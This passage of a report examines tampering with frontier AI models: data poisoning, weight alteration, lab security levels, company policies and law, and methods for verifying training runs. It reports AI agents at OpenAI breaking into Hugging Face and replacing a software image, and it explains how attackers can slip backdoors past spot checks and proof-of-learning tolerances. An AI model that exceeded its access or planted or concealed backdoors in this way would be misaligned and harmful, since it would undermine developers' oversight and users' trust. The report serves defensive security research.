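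Security tests would also have to change to cover tampering. At SL4, RAND wants testers to try to smuggle weights out. Banerjee and Aarne propose that machine-learning security firms also try to poison or sabotage a model, starting with different amounts of inside access, while teams from intelligence agencies separately try to break in. They split the task because few teams are good at both. The poisoning tests would use a replica of the training system, since a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars, but they aren't sure a replica is realistic enough.

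### Which controls stop both theft and tampering?

Several important controls in the existing levels protect against tampering as well as theft, because an intruder who can't reach the weights can neither copy nor change them. How much a control protects against tampering varies, though.

| Control | Helps against theft | Helps against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Limited outbound bandwidth | Yes | Only indirectly |
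| Approval by several people | Yes | Yes, if it covers changes to data, code and weights |
| Isolated network | Yes | Yes against remote intruders, but not against poison in imported data |
| Vetted staff | Yes | Yes, if it includes the people who write and handle data |
| Data provenance | No | Yes, mainly by helping to trace and remove suspect data |

Limiting outbound bandwidth works against theft because weights are so large. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap how much data can leave a weight enclave, so that copying a model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. For example, if the weights take up one terabyte, a cap of about 32 kilobytes a second would make copying them take about a year.

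Poisoning a model can take far less data than stealing its weights. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues come to very roughly 1.7 megabytes of text. An attacker would be sending them in, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't affect them. Even if the company limited incoming data to the same 32 kilobytes a second, they would arrive in under a minute. An intruder who could already run code in the enclave could edit the weights there without moving much data. The cap does make it harder to swap in an altered model, because it keeps attackers from taking a copy of the weights away to alter and test first.

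RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps, even as a defence against theft. Some thought they were extremely useful and would cause little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

Requiring several people to approve an action can stop a lone insider, or an intruder with one stolen account, from copying or changing a model. This works best if the system enforces it, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that no one person can act alone. At xAI, someone got around the review process and changed Grok's prompt. The SL5 standard lets each company decide which actions need two people and emphasises operations on the weights and their keys, so a company could follow it and still let one engineer add examples to a fine-tuning dataset. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve changes to datasets and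 data filters and the release of new models.

Two-person approval is also less effective for training data than for weights. Approvers can tell whether a colleague has a good reason to copy the weights, but they would have much more trouble spotting poison in thousands of ordinary-looking examples. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, even a language model given a full description of the attack missed most of the poison. For data, a second approver mainly prevents anyone from adding examples secretly.

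Isolating the network protects against remote intruders, whether they want to steal the weights or tamper with them. In a weight enclave, the rule that only signed code may run also prevents an intruder from starting a program that edits the weights. But RAND's list of attack vectors includes digital access even to networks with no outside connection. The bigger gap for tampering is that a company has to bring in training data from outside, and some of it may be poisoned.

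An employee working for a foreign intelligence service could steal weights or poison data, so vetting staff helps against both. Thiergart and colleagues want everyone to fill in a detailed background form, with interviews for the two most sensitive levels and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would always have to be present. A person's level depends largely on their access to the most sensitive models and critical infrastructure. Someone who writes post-training examples may never touch the weights, so they might get only a light check unless the company counts training data as critical.

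Monitoring employees is also likely to work better against theft than against tampering, because copying terabytes of weights is unusual, while adding a hundred examples to a dataset may be part of someone's job.

Data provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it, helps against tampering but not theft. A company that discovers a bad source can use the record to find all the data that came from it and the models trained on that data. But an accurate record doesn't make the data safe, since a poisoned web page may really have come from the recorded address. The SL5 standard usefully requires a company to also record which version of its detection software screened each piece of data, so that it can screen old data again when the software improves. These provenance rules are mainly for data from outside the company, so an employee who adds poisoned examples after the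 screening might avoid them.

Some measures against theft can make tampering harder to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want strict compartments, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. This limits what a spy can learn, but fewer people then understand enough of the training process to notice a problem. RAND also wants few copies of the weights because each is another target for thieves, but an investigator looking for tampering needs something to compare the current version with. For finished weights, a company can ease this conflict by keeping hashes in many places, since the hashes reveal nothing about the model.

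The reply to the objection is therefore about half right. The existing levels would make it much harder for an intruder to alter weights or stored data, but they do little about poisoned data that arrives through the company's normal supply. An insider with permission to change data could also get past many of the protections. A company could fairly cheaply reduce part of the insider risk by applying its approval and vetting rules to data as well as weights. Stopping poisoned data from the normal supply requires better detection methods, which tighter access controls can't provide.

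### Can any level keep out a determined state?

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND's definitions reflect this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while someone "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 then impossible and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

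RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the risk. For example, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance, a state that tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND also thinks its estimates may be too low, because most advanced operations never become public and states probably have methods that outside experts don't know.

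Thiergart and colleagues list several doubts about their own standard. Private companies can't investigate employees as thoroughly as a government can, and may need new legal powers or government help. It is unclear whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link. Current AI chips don't meet all the requirements, and their makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. They also ask whether having a company's own security chief certify its buildings provides real assurance.

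The levels still have some use. Thiergart argued in *Security* that companies could at least make attacks much more expensive. Every added barrier raises the cost of theft, because a thief has to get the weights out. A state that wants to tamper with a model can avoid many of these barriers by publishing poisoned text on the web, which remains cheap however well the company secures its computers. The levels do more to raise the cost of attacks that depend on internal access.

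### The cost to research

The higher levels would change how AI researchers work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Measures that would slow work or hinder collaboration were the most controversial. The insight levels may be even more disruptive, because they restrict conversations, documents and travel as well as access to files.

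Thiergart warned in the same talk that the strict compartments typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. US security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. The SL5 standard is designed to avoid some of these problems. It bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves but lets people and AI models run quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. The bandwidth cap could still make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because large amounts of data would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks.

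Protecting against tampering could slow research more than protecting against theft does. Few people need to copy a full set of weights, so a company can make copying slow and awkward without much harm. But researchers change datasets, filters and training code all the time, and requiring a second approval for every change would interrupt them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposed measures impose such "productivity taxes", and call for research into versions that developers would find easier to use. A company in a close race with competitors has a strong reason to put off the measures that slow its researchers most, which are likely to include the checks on data.

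## What have the labs committed to, and what does the law require?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published plans for protecting their models. Anthropic's goals are the most explicit about tampering, but the company does not treat them as firm commitments. California and the European Union also impose legal duties. If a company found that someone had tampered with a model, but nothing was stolen and nobody was hurt, California law would not require the company to report the tampering. In the EU, whether the company had to report it would depend partly on how the tampering happened.

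### Which attackers do the companies plan for?

The clearest list of attackers is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. That version set a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as state hacking that isn't aimed at a particular target. It did not cover new attacks that states develop specifically to get into Anthropic.

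Version 2.2 also narrowed the protection against insiders. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It therefore no longer covered an employee without special skills whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, though such a person might be well placed to poison training data.

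Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. Developers of such models should be able to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing or modifying weights. For models that could automate research, they should also guard against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive.

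Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, though they contain the strongest language about modified weights and powerful insiders. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, monitor its internal AI development closely and research stronger security.

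OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, names no groups of attackers, so a reader can't tell whether the company is trying to stop only criminals or also a determined state. It does cover insiders, through screening and training for employees and contractors and monitoring for unusual activity. It also requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND security levels based on what a model can do, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's protection against insiders starts at SL3, so models at SL2 may have little of it. The framework doesn't recommend SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority state operations, for any model. It uses the levels to prevent theft of weights, which leaves the same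 gap on tampering as RAND's own reports.

### What do they promise about tampering, and who checks?

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, lists sabotage and manipulation of models alongside theft. By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs that insiders, attackers or other models had manipulated training. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, some of which are meant to protect training. Anthropic reasonably keeps parts of the roadmap secret to avoid helping attackers, but this prevents outsiders from judging how much a strong majority would achieve.

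Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. According to its *Previous goals*, the reason for the project is that sophisticated attackers might one day modify Anthropic's models after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the models serve the attackers' goals.

Anthropic has dropped a routine review that compared a sample of its post-training data and rewards with its "constitution", a public document on how its Claude models should behave. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a later repeat also flagged nothing. This gives some reassurance about obvious problems, but the review looked only for serious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so it could miss poisoned data as well disguised as that in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

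OpenAI lists training data among the assets it protects and names integrity as an aim, along with confidentiality and availability. Its more detailed measures cover staff, security testing, model weights and access to models, though it says the list is incomplete. The severe risks it assesses are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation of people and loss of control over a model. A model that an intruder has secretly altered could cause several of these, but OpenAI doesn't treat tampering as a separate category.

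A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees major changes to the framework. Outside auditors examine OpenAI's security controls under two general standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These audits can show whether a company controls access as it claims to, but they aren't designed to find poisoned data.

Anthropic plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the protections work. Outside experts must review a risk report if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The board and the trust receive the reports, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision.

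Critics doubt that such policies bind the companies much. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for safety but also decides which arguments are good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that most sections on safeguards in OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI was rewriting the policy again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

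Both complaints apply to tampering. A company that carried out every measure it had listed would still have to decide for itself how much evidence it needed before trusting a model.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

When OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. In its July statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the new controls would slow research. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in the two companies' networks.

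OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes longer-term changes. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run untrusted code, including code written by its models. It designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and began improving its security logs.

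OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold.

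OpenAI published more details in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring finds a model has reached the internet. Research jobs can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. OpenAI also uses AI tools to check code changes for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

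These changes are mainly meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but several would also hinder a human attacker. Stronger isolation and fewer permanent access rights should make it harder for anyone to replace a software image, as the agents did in July. The monitoring helps less against people, because an employee who edits a dataset by hand produces no model activity for the detectors to examine. OpenAI doesn't mention any new checks on datasets or stored checkpoints in its August post.

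### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company is continuing smaller-scale research.

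The start of pre-training is a sensible time to tighten security, because a company that finds serious poisoning later may have to repeat the run. Six weeks could be enough to restrict access to data or add monitoring, but it is too short for the slower measures in the SL5 standard, such as new buildings and redesigned chips. Anthropic's own deadline for its list of security improvements is July 2027, about six months after the run would begin on the current schedule.

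### How secure are the labs now?

In May 2025, Thiergart gave the most specific public estimate of companies' security levels (SLs). Thiergart thought most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, while perhaps a few very advanced ones had started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which then had about 40 people from across the industry, but gave this as a personal estimate and noted that companies don't publish their levels.

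This estimate is a year and a half old. Companies have since added protections, but AI models have also become much better at breaking into computer systems, so it is unclear how the overall balance has changed. Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" doesn't correspond to a RAND level. None of these statements is based on a published outside test of a company's security level, and they are mainly about theft, not tampering.

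Thiergart also warned that states would have more reason to sabotage each other's AI once AI was doing much of the research that improves AI. A company that lost several weeks at that point might never catch up. By this argument, a company has reason to protect the integrity of its models even if rivals already have equally good models and little need to steal them.

### Which duties are binding?

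California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It binds developers of the largest models, with stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above that threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This requirement covers tampering with weights but doesn't mention training data.

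Under SB 53, a company's published promises can become legally binding. OpenAI complies through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it could be fined up to $1 million per violation if it failed to do what the framework describes. But OpenAI chooses the framework's wording, and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken a general promise to maintain integrity. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and meets SB 53's requirements with a separate document.

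The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance with these duties by following the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to define which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of its plan under the code, so the full plan may name the attackers that the framework leaves out.

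NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, advises developers to check the integrity of training data before using it and to look for signs of poisoning. A government agency or customer could make this advice binding by writing it into a contract, but NIST can't penalise a company that ignores it.

### Would a company have to report tampering if nothing was stolen?

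California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a company found that someone had altered a checkpoint, but no weights had left its systems and the model hadn't harmed anyone, it would have no duty to report the alteration under that part of the law. Poisoned training data isn't listed as a critical safety incident, although a company would have to report a catastrophe that resulted from it.

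The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that sign the code of practice go further, agreeing to report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The code's examples include cyberattacks and the copying of weights. If an intruder had altered the checkpoint, the company would probably have to report it. The duty is less clear if an employee used their normal access, and even less clear if the poisoned data came from a public web page, because there may have been no breach.

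In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggests that future law define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would cover the altered checkpoint, but it might not cover data poisoning, because there the developer's own training program changes the weights, as it is supposed to. A definition that also named training data would close this gap.

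A duty to report confirmed tampering could miss most cases, because companies might suspect tampering but never confirm it. A rule that covered every suspicious test result would send regulators too many false alarms. A possible compromise is to require a confidential report once a company has evidence of unauthorised access to data, weights or training code and can't rule out that they were changed. The Fireworks case suggests that investigators may need several weeks just to establish what an intruder reached, so the rule would have to let companies revise their first reports.

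### Red teams, standards and shared warnings

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to pay for regular attacks on AI companies by friendly "red teams". They base the idea on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and helped lead to what became US Cyber Command. The AI programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year it could be mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.

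Tests of this kind would provide better evidence than a company's description of its own defences, but they would be weakest on pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to test poisoning at this stage, because later training may remove the planted behaviour, and a successful attack on a real model could force the company to restart training. They would also keep the results classified to avoid helping attackers, and share only anonymised lessons with other participants, so customers couldn't tell which companies had done badly.

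A deeper objection is that the exercises would teach intelligence agencies how to compromise the country's most important AI systems. They might later want a model that secretly served them, and foreign governments would have reason to suspect that they had one. Using separate teams for break-ins and poisoning, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, would limit what each team learned. Both teams would still need independent oversight, and the proposal doesn't specify who would provide it.

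Banerjee and Aarne also want voluntary NIST standards that add integrity to the RAND levels. These would cover the running system as well as training, for example by including a way to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using. Voluntary standards are quick to revise and let companies try different methods. But competition discourages companies from adopting the slowest and most expensive measures, which may matter most for preventing tampering. Making the standards a condition of government contracts would strengthen the incentive, but only for companies that want the contracts. Certifying a company as protected against poisoning would also be risky while nobody can reliably detect poisoning.

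Their third proposal is a centre where AI developers, cloud companies and US security agencies would share warnings. The agencies could pass on information about attackers and newly found software flaws, and a company that discovered a poisoning attempt could alert the others. The US government's AI Action Plan already calls for an information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that this centre would focus on critical infrastructure that uses AI, not the companies that develop the models. They also want explicit legal protection for sharing details of data poisoning, because existing antitrust exemptions for cybersecurity information might not apply.

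This is probably the easiest of the three proposals to put into practice, since other industries already have such centres. Its main weakness is that companies would choose what to share. A company that suspected a backdoor in its best-selling model would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a leak from the centre could show the attacker what investigators had found. Confidential reporting and legal protection would reduce these worries but would not help with tampering that no member had noticed.

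## How can a lab show that its data and training were not altered?

A lab has to show that nobody changed its stored files outside the approved process, and ordinary security tools can do most of this. It also has to show that the declared data and training program produced the final weights. Researchers have proposed several ways to check that, but have tested them mostly on small models. Neither kind of check detects data that was already poisoned when the lab approved it.

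### Tracking the files

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a set of controls that together track data from its arrival at a lab to the finished model. The data might be post-training examples that the lab bought from a supplier.

When examples arrive, the lab records their source. For web text, it records a stable address and the time of download. For synthetic text, it records the name of the model that wrote it. These records help the lab find files with no legitimate origin, such as a thousand extra examples that nobody ordered, but they miss poison that the supplier itself delivered. The model's name matters because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own output. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want labs to be especially careful with text from the model they are training.

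The lab records the hash of each training data file and puts the files in write-once storage, where programs can read them but can't overwrite them. Anyone who wants to change the examples then has to add a new file, which will have a different hash. These steps don't protect against changes made before the lab stored the files. An intruder could also change the training job's settings to make it read a different file, so the training program should check the hash of every file it opens against an approved list.

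Next, programs clean, filter and convert the examples. For each transformation, the lab can log the program, its version and the hashes of its input and output. An investigator can then rerun the program on the stored input. If the output hash differs, either someone changed the data or the program doesn't behave consistently. This check won't detect malicious code in the recorded version of the program, because the rerun will produce the same poisoned output. It also misses changes that the training program makes in memory after reading a file, unless the lab logs hashes of the data as it enters the model.

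The lab can test its filters by planting known-bad samples that they should catch. If these get through, someone may have replaced or weakened a filter. This test won't reveal a filter that someone has altered to let through only one unusual kind of poison. Detecting a small loss of accuracy also takes many samples. A filter weakened from catching 99.9% of bad samples to 99% would still catch all of 100 planted samples about 37% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the weakened filter would miss about ten, while the original would miss about one, so the change would be much easier to notice.

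Approval by several people mainly defends against secret changes by one person. It works best if the approvers sign the hash of the exact dataset or filter they reviewed, so that nobody can substitute another version afterwards. It does not catch poison that the approvers don't recognise, or changes by people who conspire or follow an executive's order.

Finally, the lab signs its checkpoints. Large models fill many files, so the signature has to cover a complete list of them. *BadEngram* (2026) studied backdoors in the memory components that some language models have. The attack altered six blocks of weights that connect the memory to the rest of a Qwen model but left the memory table unchanged, so checking only the table would have missed the change. A signed list with the hash of every file exposed it. A signature can't reveal changes made before the signing, a compromised signing system,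 or changes in the computer's memory after the check.

### Why training has no reference hash

A finished dataset should keep the same hash, but training changes the weights at every step, so nobody can know what the hash after step 5,001 should be without calculating that step. To get a hash to compare against, the lab has to start from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and recalculate step 5,001 with the same data. Comparing the hashes works only if the two calculations match bit for bit.

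The same computation often gives different results on different types of GPU, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three digits, for example, rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units. Types of GPU differ in the number of these units and in memory speed, so they add the numbers in different orders.

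Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and settings meant to make the results repeatable. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types diverged. Without such settings, results can differ even between runs on one machine. *DASH* (2026) reports differences of about 0.0001 between identical calculations of the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), differences this small lead to meaningfully different models over a whole training run.

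Banerjee and Aarne call for research into repeatable runs, and some of it has since succeeded. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training system for a very large model that fixes the order of addition throughout, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek made runs repeatable for debugging and consistent behaviour, but an auditor could also use that repeatability. Other attempts have lost more speed. One rewrite of the basic GPU programs slowed matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in training, by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem" and mentions a method for running models that at first reduced speed by about 62%, then by about 34% after another team improved it.

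Fixing the order on one kind of machine doesn't by itself let an auditor repeat the work on another. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses this harder case with training that produces identical bits across platforms and across different ways of dividing the work among chips.

### Replaying parts of a run

Most proposals for verifying training are designed for a client who pays another company to train a model and wants to know whether it did the job honestly. In a tampering case, the dishonest party is an intruder or insider, and a separate team at the lab could do the checking. That team needs its own machines and records, because an intruder who controlled both the training systems and the team's systems could make their records agree.

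The basic method is proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and logs the settings and the order of the data. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. To allow for hardware differences, the verifier accepts any distance below a threshold. Checking every interval would take as much computation as the original run, so Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the largest changes in weights, expecting faked records to contain suspicious jumps.

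Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, exploited both shortcuts. An attacker can hide false steps within the distance the verifier tolerates, and can also steer the verifier towards steps that will pass if they know how it chooses them. Fang and colleagues were faking a training record for a stolen model, but an attacker hiding a backdoor can use the same tolerance. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

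*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to verify which data went into a model, a task it calls proof-of-training-data. It keeps the replays and adds two tests that take less compute. The first relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has not. If the log lists certain examples just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do slightly better on them. A verifier can catch invented checkpoints or skipped data by testing 1% of the examples.

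In the second test, the trainer calculates the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit in one example completely changes the order, so a dishonest trainer can't easily find another dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

These tests are weakest against undisclosed additions, which an attacker planting a backdoor is likely to make. The verifier can't test whether a model remembers examples that aren't in the log. Replaying a segment reveals these additions, and in an experiment with GPT-2, adding 5% of unrelated data to one segment also caused a visible jump in the weights. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

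Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the model, which usually removes the hardware differences. But two GPUs can still round differently when a number is close to a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice in close cases. In the experiments, the auditor did this at most about 25 times per step, and its weights matched the trainer's exactly.

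Hashes become useful again when the auditor can reproduce the checkpoints exactly. The trainer combines the hashes of all checkpoints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. If the auditor's final hash matches the trainer's, every checkpoint matches too. If it differs, they can work back through the pairs to find the first checkpoint that doesn't match, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run. A dishonest trainer could log false rounding choices, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't allow a chosen backdoor, because every available choice still leads to a model trained on the correct data.

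### How much does a random check catch?

Suppose a lab rechecks each training step with a probability of 10%, and an attacker has altered 20 steps. Each altered step has a 90% chance of being skipped, so the chance of missing all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%, and the chance of checking at least one is about 88%. If the attacker altered only one step, the chance of checking it is 10%.

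This calculation assumes that the lab selects each step independently and that the attacker can't predict the selection or change the records afterwards. It also assumes that a check always recognises an altered step. If a check recognises an altered step only 90% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 altered steps falls to about 85%.

Random rechecking is also less likely to catch altered steps if the lab can't select each step separately, and often it can't. Rechecking a single step requires a checkpoint from just before it, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving one at every step would create major storage problems. For a model with 32 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes 64 gigabytes, so saving one at every step of a 100,000-step run would take 6.4 petabytes. If a lab instead saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and rechecks a random 10% of the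 segments between checkpoints, it has only about a 10% chance of catching 20 consecutive altered steps that all fall in one segment.

Attackers therefore do better by concentrating their changes. If an intruder spread 250 undeclared documents across 250 training steps, a check of 10% of steps would almost certainly select one containing a document. But the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, which would all fit into one 491,520-token step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random, so their main result doesn't show whether putting them all in one step would leave a lasting backdoor.

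### OVIG: comparing gradients

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed a check for companies that adapt existing models for clients. The company doing the training publishes hashes of its checkpoints before a random draw selects which training intervals a committee will replay. The committee compares gradients, rather than weights, at the end of each interval. It looks at how the differences are distributed over many individual numbers, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few of them. Su and colleagues measured how much honest runs differ on ten types of GPU and set the limit at three times that difference.

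The researchers tested OVIG on a language model, Qwen3-4B, and on three older models for text classification, image recognition and image generation. It caught every attack in the intervals it replayed, including one in which the trainer replaced a single word or word fragment in an input. In a further test, an attacker with full knowledge of the limit tried to flip predictions in which the model's leading answers were nearly tied, which should be the easiest to flip. On Qwen3-4B, this attack worked 86% of the time with no check, every time under a proof-of-learning check that replayed 2,000 steps at a time, and never under OVIG.

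Ordinary tests would not have revealed this attack. In longer runs of Qwen3-4B and the image-recognition model, the attacker changed all ten targeted predictions in each, while overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. In the set-up Su and colleagues used to estimate costs, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals and the committee replays 25, so a single altered interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. OVIG is supposed to make up for this by requiring a deposit, about $493 in this example, which the training company loses if the committee catches an altered interval. That may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it is too little to deter an intelligence service.

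The main experiments were also easier to check than the model's size suggests, because they trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights. In a further test with about a billion trained weights, honest runs stayed within the limit, but this test didn't include attacks. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser state, the running averages that many training programs use to decide how far to move each weight.

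### SciCheck: checking statistics and segments

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines replays with a screening test that needs less computation. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with those the trainer submitted, then replays ten random segments of 50 steps each. The models had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

SciCheck had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 on the three kinds of model, where a score of 1 means that a detector misses no attacks and raises no false alarms. It caught every run in which the trainer reversed some of the gradients or used wrong labels. It did worse when the trainer skipped part of the run and invented the missing records. When the trainer skipped 10% of the steps, between 31% and 47% of the runs passed. The statistics gave almost no help in detecting these runs because the trainer had copied them from honest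 training, so nearly all the detection came from the replays.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 replayed segments would catch at least 95% of such runs. A backdoor planted in a single segment is much harder to catch, and their ten replays would find it only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Hardware noise also forced them to set a very loose tolerance for one kind of model. At its loosest, the tolerance would pass a replay whose final weights differed from the recorded ones by up to 84% of the distance the weights had moved during the segment.

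They also point out two loopholes that any lab using spot checks would have to close. If the verifier announces which segments it has chosen to check during the run, the trainer can cheat freely once the last check is over. A trainer could also submit honest segments from one run with the final model from another. To prevent this, the verifier has to confirm that each segment starts from the weights at the end of the previous one and that the last segment ends with the submitted model.

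### Letting later training remove a backdoor

Honest training after an attack can weaken a backdoor. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could reduce the checking needed. They simulated 100 trainers taking turns updating a small image classifier, ResNet-18. Half of the trainers were malicious and tried to make it misclassify pictures containing a small patch of pixels.

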